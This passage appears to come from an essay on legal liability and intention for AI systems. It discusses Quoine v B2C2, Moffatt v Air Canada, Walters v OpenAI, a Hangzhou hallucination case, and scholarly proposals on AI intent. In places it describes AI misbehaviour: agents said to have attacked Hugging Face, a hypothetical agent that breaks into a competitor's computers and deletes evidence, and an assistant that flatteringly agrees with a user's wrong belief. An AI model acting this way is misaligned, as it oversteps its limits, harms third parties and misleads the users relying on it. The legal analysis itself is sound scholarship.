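Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades while they were happening. Four of the five judges therefore examined Boonen's state of mind from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his price, and whether he had set it to take advantage of that. The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the software running and protect the company. Boonen had lowered it from 50 bitcoins to 10 and thought a trade at that price was unlikely. The majority accepted these findings and held that Quoine had broken its contract. They also thought the buyers' mistake was about how the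 exchange would work, not about a term of the contract.

The morning after the trades, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown". The majority said this showed only what he knew afterwards. Mance, who dissented, would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. He would have let Quoine cancel the trades, because the email showed that B2C2 had seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. The majority found this test artificial, because both sides had chosen to let programs trade without a chance to check the terms first.

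The two tests use interpreters with different evidence. Boonen knew his program but not the trades, while Mance's trader knows about the trades as well. Neither test depends on what the software believed. Mance's test uses the judgement a trader would have made to decide who should bear the loss, even if nobody at B2C2 recognised the mistake at the time.

### Programs that learn

The majority's test is for deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. The trial judge expected the law to develop, particularly for AI that could be said to "have a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* applies this phrase to systems that may give different outputs for the same input.

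But varying output is a poor sign of a mind. A program that chose its prices with a random number generator would not be deterministic, but nobody would think it had a mind. A language model that always chose the most probable token would be close to deterministic, even though no programmer had chosen its answer about Australia. Boonen's state of mind was informative because he had chosen the price himself and could explain why.

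SCL's *Explainable machine learning* doubts that the programmer's knowledge is the right test for systems that learn. It quotes the UK Supreme Court's 2018 prediction that courts used to identifying the governing mind of a corporation would be able to do the same for robots. A court can look for a director or manager whose knowledge counts as the corporation's. A company that develops a language model also has directors, but probably none of them has ever considered the particular answer that caused the harm.

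### False statements by chatbots

A court can sometimes decide who is responsible for a false statement without finding that anybody knew it was false. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket. It also linked to a page on the airline's website that said they couldn't. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied in time, but Air Canada refused the refund.

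In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, the tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. The tribunal awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees. To succeed in such a claim, a customer has to prove that:

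- the company owed the customer a duty of care
- its statement was untrue or misleading
- it made the statement negligently
- the customer reasonably relied on the statement
- the customer suffered a loss as a result

Nothing on this list concerns what the chatbot believed. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees the decision as a small step from earlier ones about pre-programmed tools. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, cautions that it is a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the decision offers limited guidance on systems whose answers a company can't easily foresee.

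Knowledge matters more in American defamation law. A journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. ChatGPT falsely told him that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money. Riehl learned within 90 minutes that this was false. Walters sued OpenAI, and a Georgia court ruled against him in May 2025. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) explains that the court gave three independent reasons, concerning the statement's meaning, OpenAI's fault and Walters's lack of damages.

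To decide what the reply meant, the court asked how a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have understood it. Riehl had seen warnings about errors and knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things, so a reasonable reader in that position would not have taken the reply as fact without checking it. The think tank AEI adds that OpenAI told users in its terms of service not to treat its output as their only source of factual information. A reader who had never used a chatbot and saw the same words without a warning might reasonably have believed them.

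Walters was a public figure. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), he therefore had to prove fault with clear and convincing evidence that OpenAI knew the statement was false or was aware that it was probably circulating false information. OpenAI (2023) had told the court that it knew nothing of Walters or the replies. On this approach, fault depends on what the company knew, so it doesn't matter whether some state inside the network classified the accusation as false.

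Walters also argued that OpenAI was negligent in releasing a product it knew would make mistakes. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* reports that the court answered that this would make developers liable for every error, however careful they were. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done. Goldman thinks the claim was too weak for the decision to reveal much about stronger ones.

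In a Chinese case, a user called Liang asked a chatbot about a university in June 2025, and it described a campus that didn't exist. According to City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000. Court says it doesn't have to pay*, the chatbot told Liang that it would pay him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and advised him to sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued the developer there for 9,999 yuan. The court dismissed the claim in January 2026, and Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* reports that neither side appealed.

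According to Sixth Tone, a Chinese news site, the court found that the promise wasn't binding because the AI had no civil legal status, so it couldn't make a legally binding expression of intent, and because the developer had not authorised it to make one on the company's behalf. CADE's *Chinese court rules AI developer not automatically liable for hallucination errors* adds that users who sue over false information have to show fault and concrete damage.

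The ruling about the promise concerns legal status and authority, not psychology. An employee may intend to promise a refund but lack the authority to bind the employer, and a company can make a binding promise without a brain. The court could have agreed with an interpretationist that the chatbot intended to pay Liang and still dismissed his claim.

### Risky agents without intentions

If a rule requires knowledge and only people can have knowledge, companies may be able to avoid the rule by using software. A publisher that replaced its writers with a language model, for example, might escape liability for a statement that any of those writers would have known was false.

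In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that current AI agents don't have intentions as humans do, so rules that depend on intention might give immunity to people who use these agents. To prevent this, they propose that courts apply objective standards, which assess conduct without considering anyone's state of mind. They argue that the people who design, deploy and use AI should be responsible for it. Companies would then have to bear the costs of the risks they create.

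This would change what the parties argue about, but claimants could still lose. Walters failed to show negligence, which is already judged by an objective standard, because he had no evidence of what precautions would have been reasonable.

A developer might also say that it could not have foreseen a harm because nobody understands how the network produced it. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that accepting this excuse would misplace responsibility. A company that knows its assistant gives in to insistent users can foresee that some of them will act on wrong answers, even if it can't say which weights cause this behavior.

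Ayres and Balkin limit their claim about intentions to the agents that existed when they wrote. An interpretationist could say that some newer agents do have intentions, including those that attacked Hugging Face. Objective standards would still be largely justified, because a company can take precautions and pay compensation whatever its agents intend. But they are less suitable for rules that treat deliberate harm as worse than carelessness, because courts can't distinguish the two if every harm an AI agent causes counts only as somebody's carelessness.

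### Intention without legal personhood

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue for attributing intention to AI systems in law. They cite experiments in which autonomous agents pursued goals persistently and developed their own strategies. They propose factors a court could use to decide whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional under a particular rule.

Gervais and Nay don't want to make AI systems legal persons. According to the law firm Jones Walker, they treat legal personhood as a separate question from how courts assign intent and responsibility. A court could treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional and hold its developer, operator or user responsible for it.

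Suppose a company tells an AI agent to win more customers, and the agent breaks into a competitor's computers, which nobody at the company wanted or expected. Ayres and Balkin would ask whether the company had taken reasonable care. Gervais and Nay's approach might also allow a court to treat the break-in as intentional, perhaps because the agent tried several ways in and then deleted the evidence. Calling the break-in intentional describes it better than calling it an accident, but the company would then be liable for a deliberate wrong that no human committed. Employers can already be liable in a similar way for wrongs their employees commit at work.

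In a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan gives a reason not to rely on legal personhood. Corporations, Hindu idols and other nonhuman legal persons have always acted through human officeholders, whom courts can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may act without a human officeholder. Making it a legal person would not give the court a witness who could explain what the agent knew.

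People outside the courts may also need an equivalent of intention for AI. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should design agents that obey human laws. Testing whether an agent obeyed the law on fraud would involve the same difficulties as testing whether a model lies.

For claims like Moffatt's, Ayres and Balkin's approach is enough, and it spares the court a difficult inquiry. Gervais and Nay have the stronger argument where a rule distinguishes deliberate acts from careless ones, provided courts can apply the factors reliably.

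### The court's interpreter and the philosophers'

Lewis's interpreter has all the physical facts, but a court has only the evidence the parties produce. If a party withholds evidence without a good explanation, the court may assume that it would have hurt that party's case, an inference the ideal interpreter never needs to make. In *Moffatt*, Air Canada gave no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so the Civil Resolution Tribunal accepted the customer's figure.

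A court also has to reach a decision when the evidence is poor. Moffatt had to show that his claims were more likely true than not, a probability above 0.5. The formula for the safety team's threshold gives the same figure if mistakes in either direction are equally bad. The "clear and convincing evidence" standard requires a higher probability. If two hypotheses about the Canberra assistant were equally likely, a claimant who had to prove one of them would lose. The loss would not show that the other hypothesis was true, or that there was no fact about which was right.

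Courts also use "knowledge" more broadly than philosophers do. The Singapore Court of Appeal explains that actual knowledge includes wilful blindness, when someone shuts his eyes to the obvious. Constructive knowledge is what a reasonable person in the same position would have known, so a court can find that someone had constructive knowledge of a fact even when it is sure he never believed it.

### Whether the finding is about the machine

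One way to tell whether a legal finding describes a mind is to ask what evidence would show it was wrong. If Boonen had never thought of the buyers' mistake, a finding that he actually knew about it would have been wrong, but a finding of constructive knowledge could still have been correct, because courts use constructive knowledge to hold people responsible for what they should have known.

A court's finding that an AI system knew something could simply allocate responsibility, or it could also describe the system. Suppose a statute said that a company is deemed to know every fact in its assistant's training data. The statute would only allocate responsibility, because the company couldn't defend itself with experiments showing that the assistant didn't know one of these facts. If a court instead used factors like Gervais and Nay's, the company could argue in its defense that its agent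 gave up whenever it met an obstacle. The finding would then describe the agent as well as allocate responsibility. Interpretationists and representationalists could still disagree about whether the agent really had intentions, but the court wouldn't have to decide between them.

None of the courts in these four cases attributed a belief or an intention to a machine. Their decisions allocate responsibility among people and companies, so they aren't evidence about whether language models have beliefs.

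### The traveller's claim

Suppose the assistant in the Canberra example belongs to a travel company. A customer has a meeting at Australia's parliament and insists that the capital is Sydney. The assistant agrees, so the customer pays 850 dollars to fly there and then another 250 dollars to reach Canberra. A direct ticket would have cost 900 dollars, so the wrong answer costs him 200 dollars.

If a court applied the test from *Moffatt*, the company would probably owe its customer a duty of care, and its statement was plainly untrue. The customer could use the tester's 1,000 replies to show negligence. If the company had seen them before he booked and done nothing, it would have known about a specific fault that anyone could reproduce. That would be stronger evidence than Walters had, since he relied on OpenAI's general knowledge that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

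The hardest thing for the customer to prove would be that he relied on the assistant. Moffatt had asked the chatbot about something he didn't know, but this customer told the assistant the answer. The company could argue that he relied on his own mistake and would have flown to Sydney anyway. He would have a better case if he had heard from a friend that the capital was Sydney and waited to book until the assistant confirmed it. It would help the company if it had prominently warned users that the assistant often agrees with them when they are wrong.

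The customer wouldn't have to prove that the assistant knew the right answer. An engineer's evidence that a probe classified "Sydney" as false could still help him by showing that the company could have caught the error with reasonable care. If the engineer had told the company about the error before he booked, that would also be evidence of what the company knew. If she discovered it only after the trip, her evidence would be like Boonen's email, which came too late to show what Boonen knew at the time of the trades.

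What the assistant believed might matter if the customer claimed fraud, because he would have to show that the statement was knowingly or recklessly false. If no employee had read the conversation, he might ask the court to treat the assistant's knowledge as the company's. He would then need evidence of what the assistant believed during that conversation, since its belief might have changed when he insisted. If the tester restarted the conversation and the assistant wrote "Canberra" on a form for a government official just after telling the customer "Sydney", the court would have some evidence that its belief had not changed.
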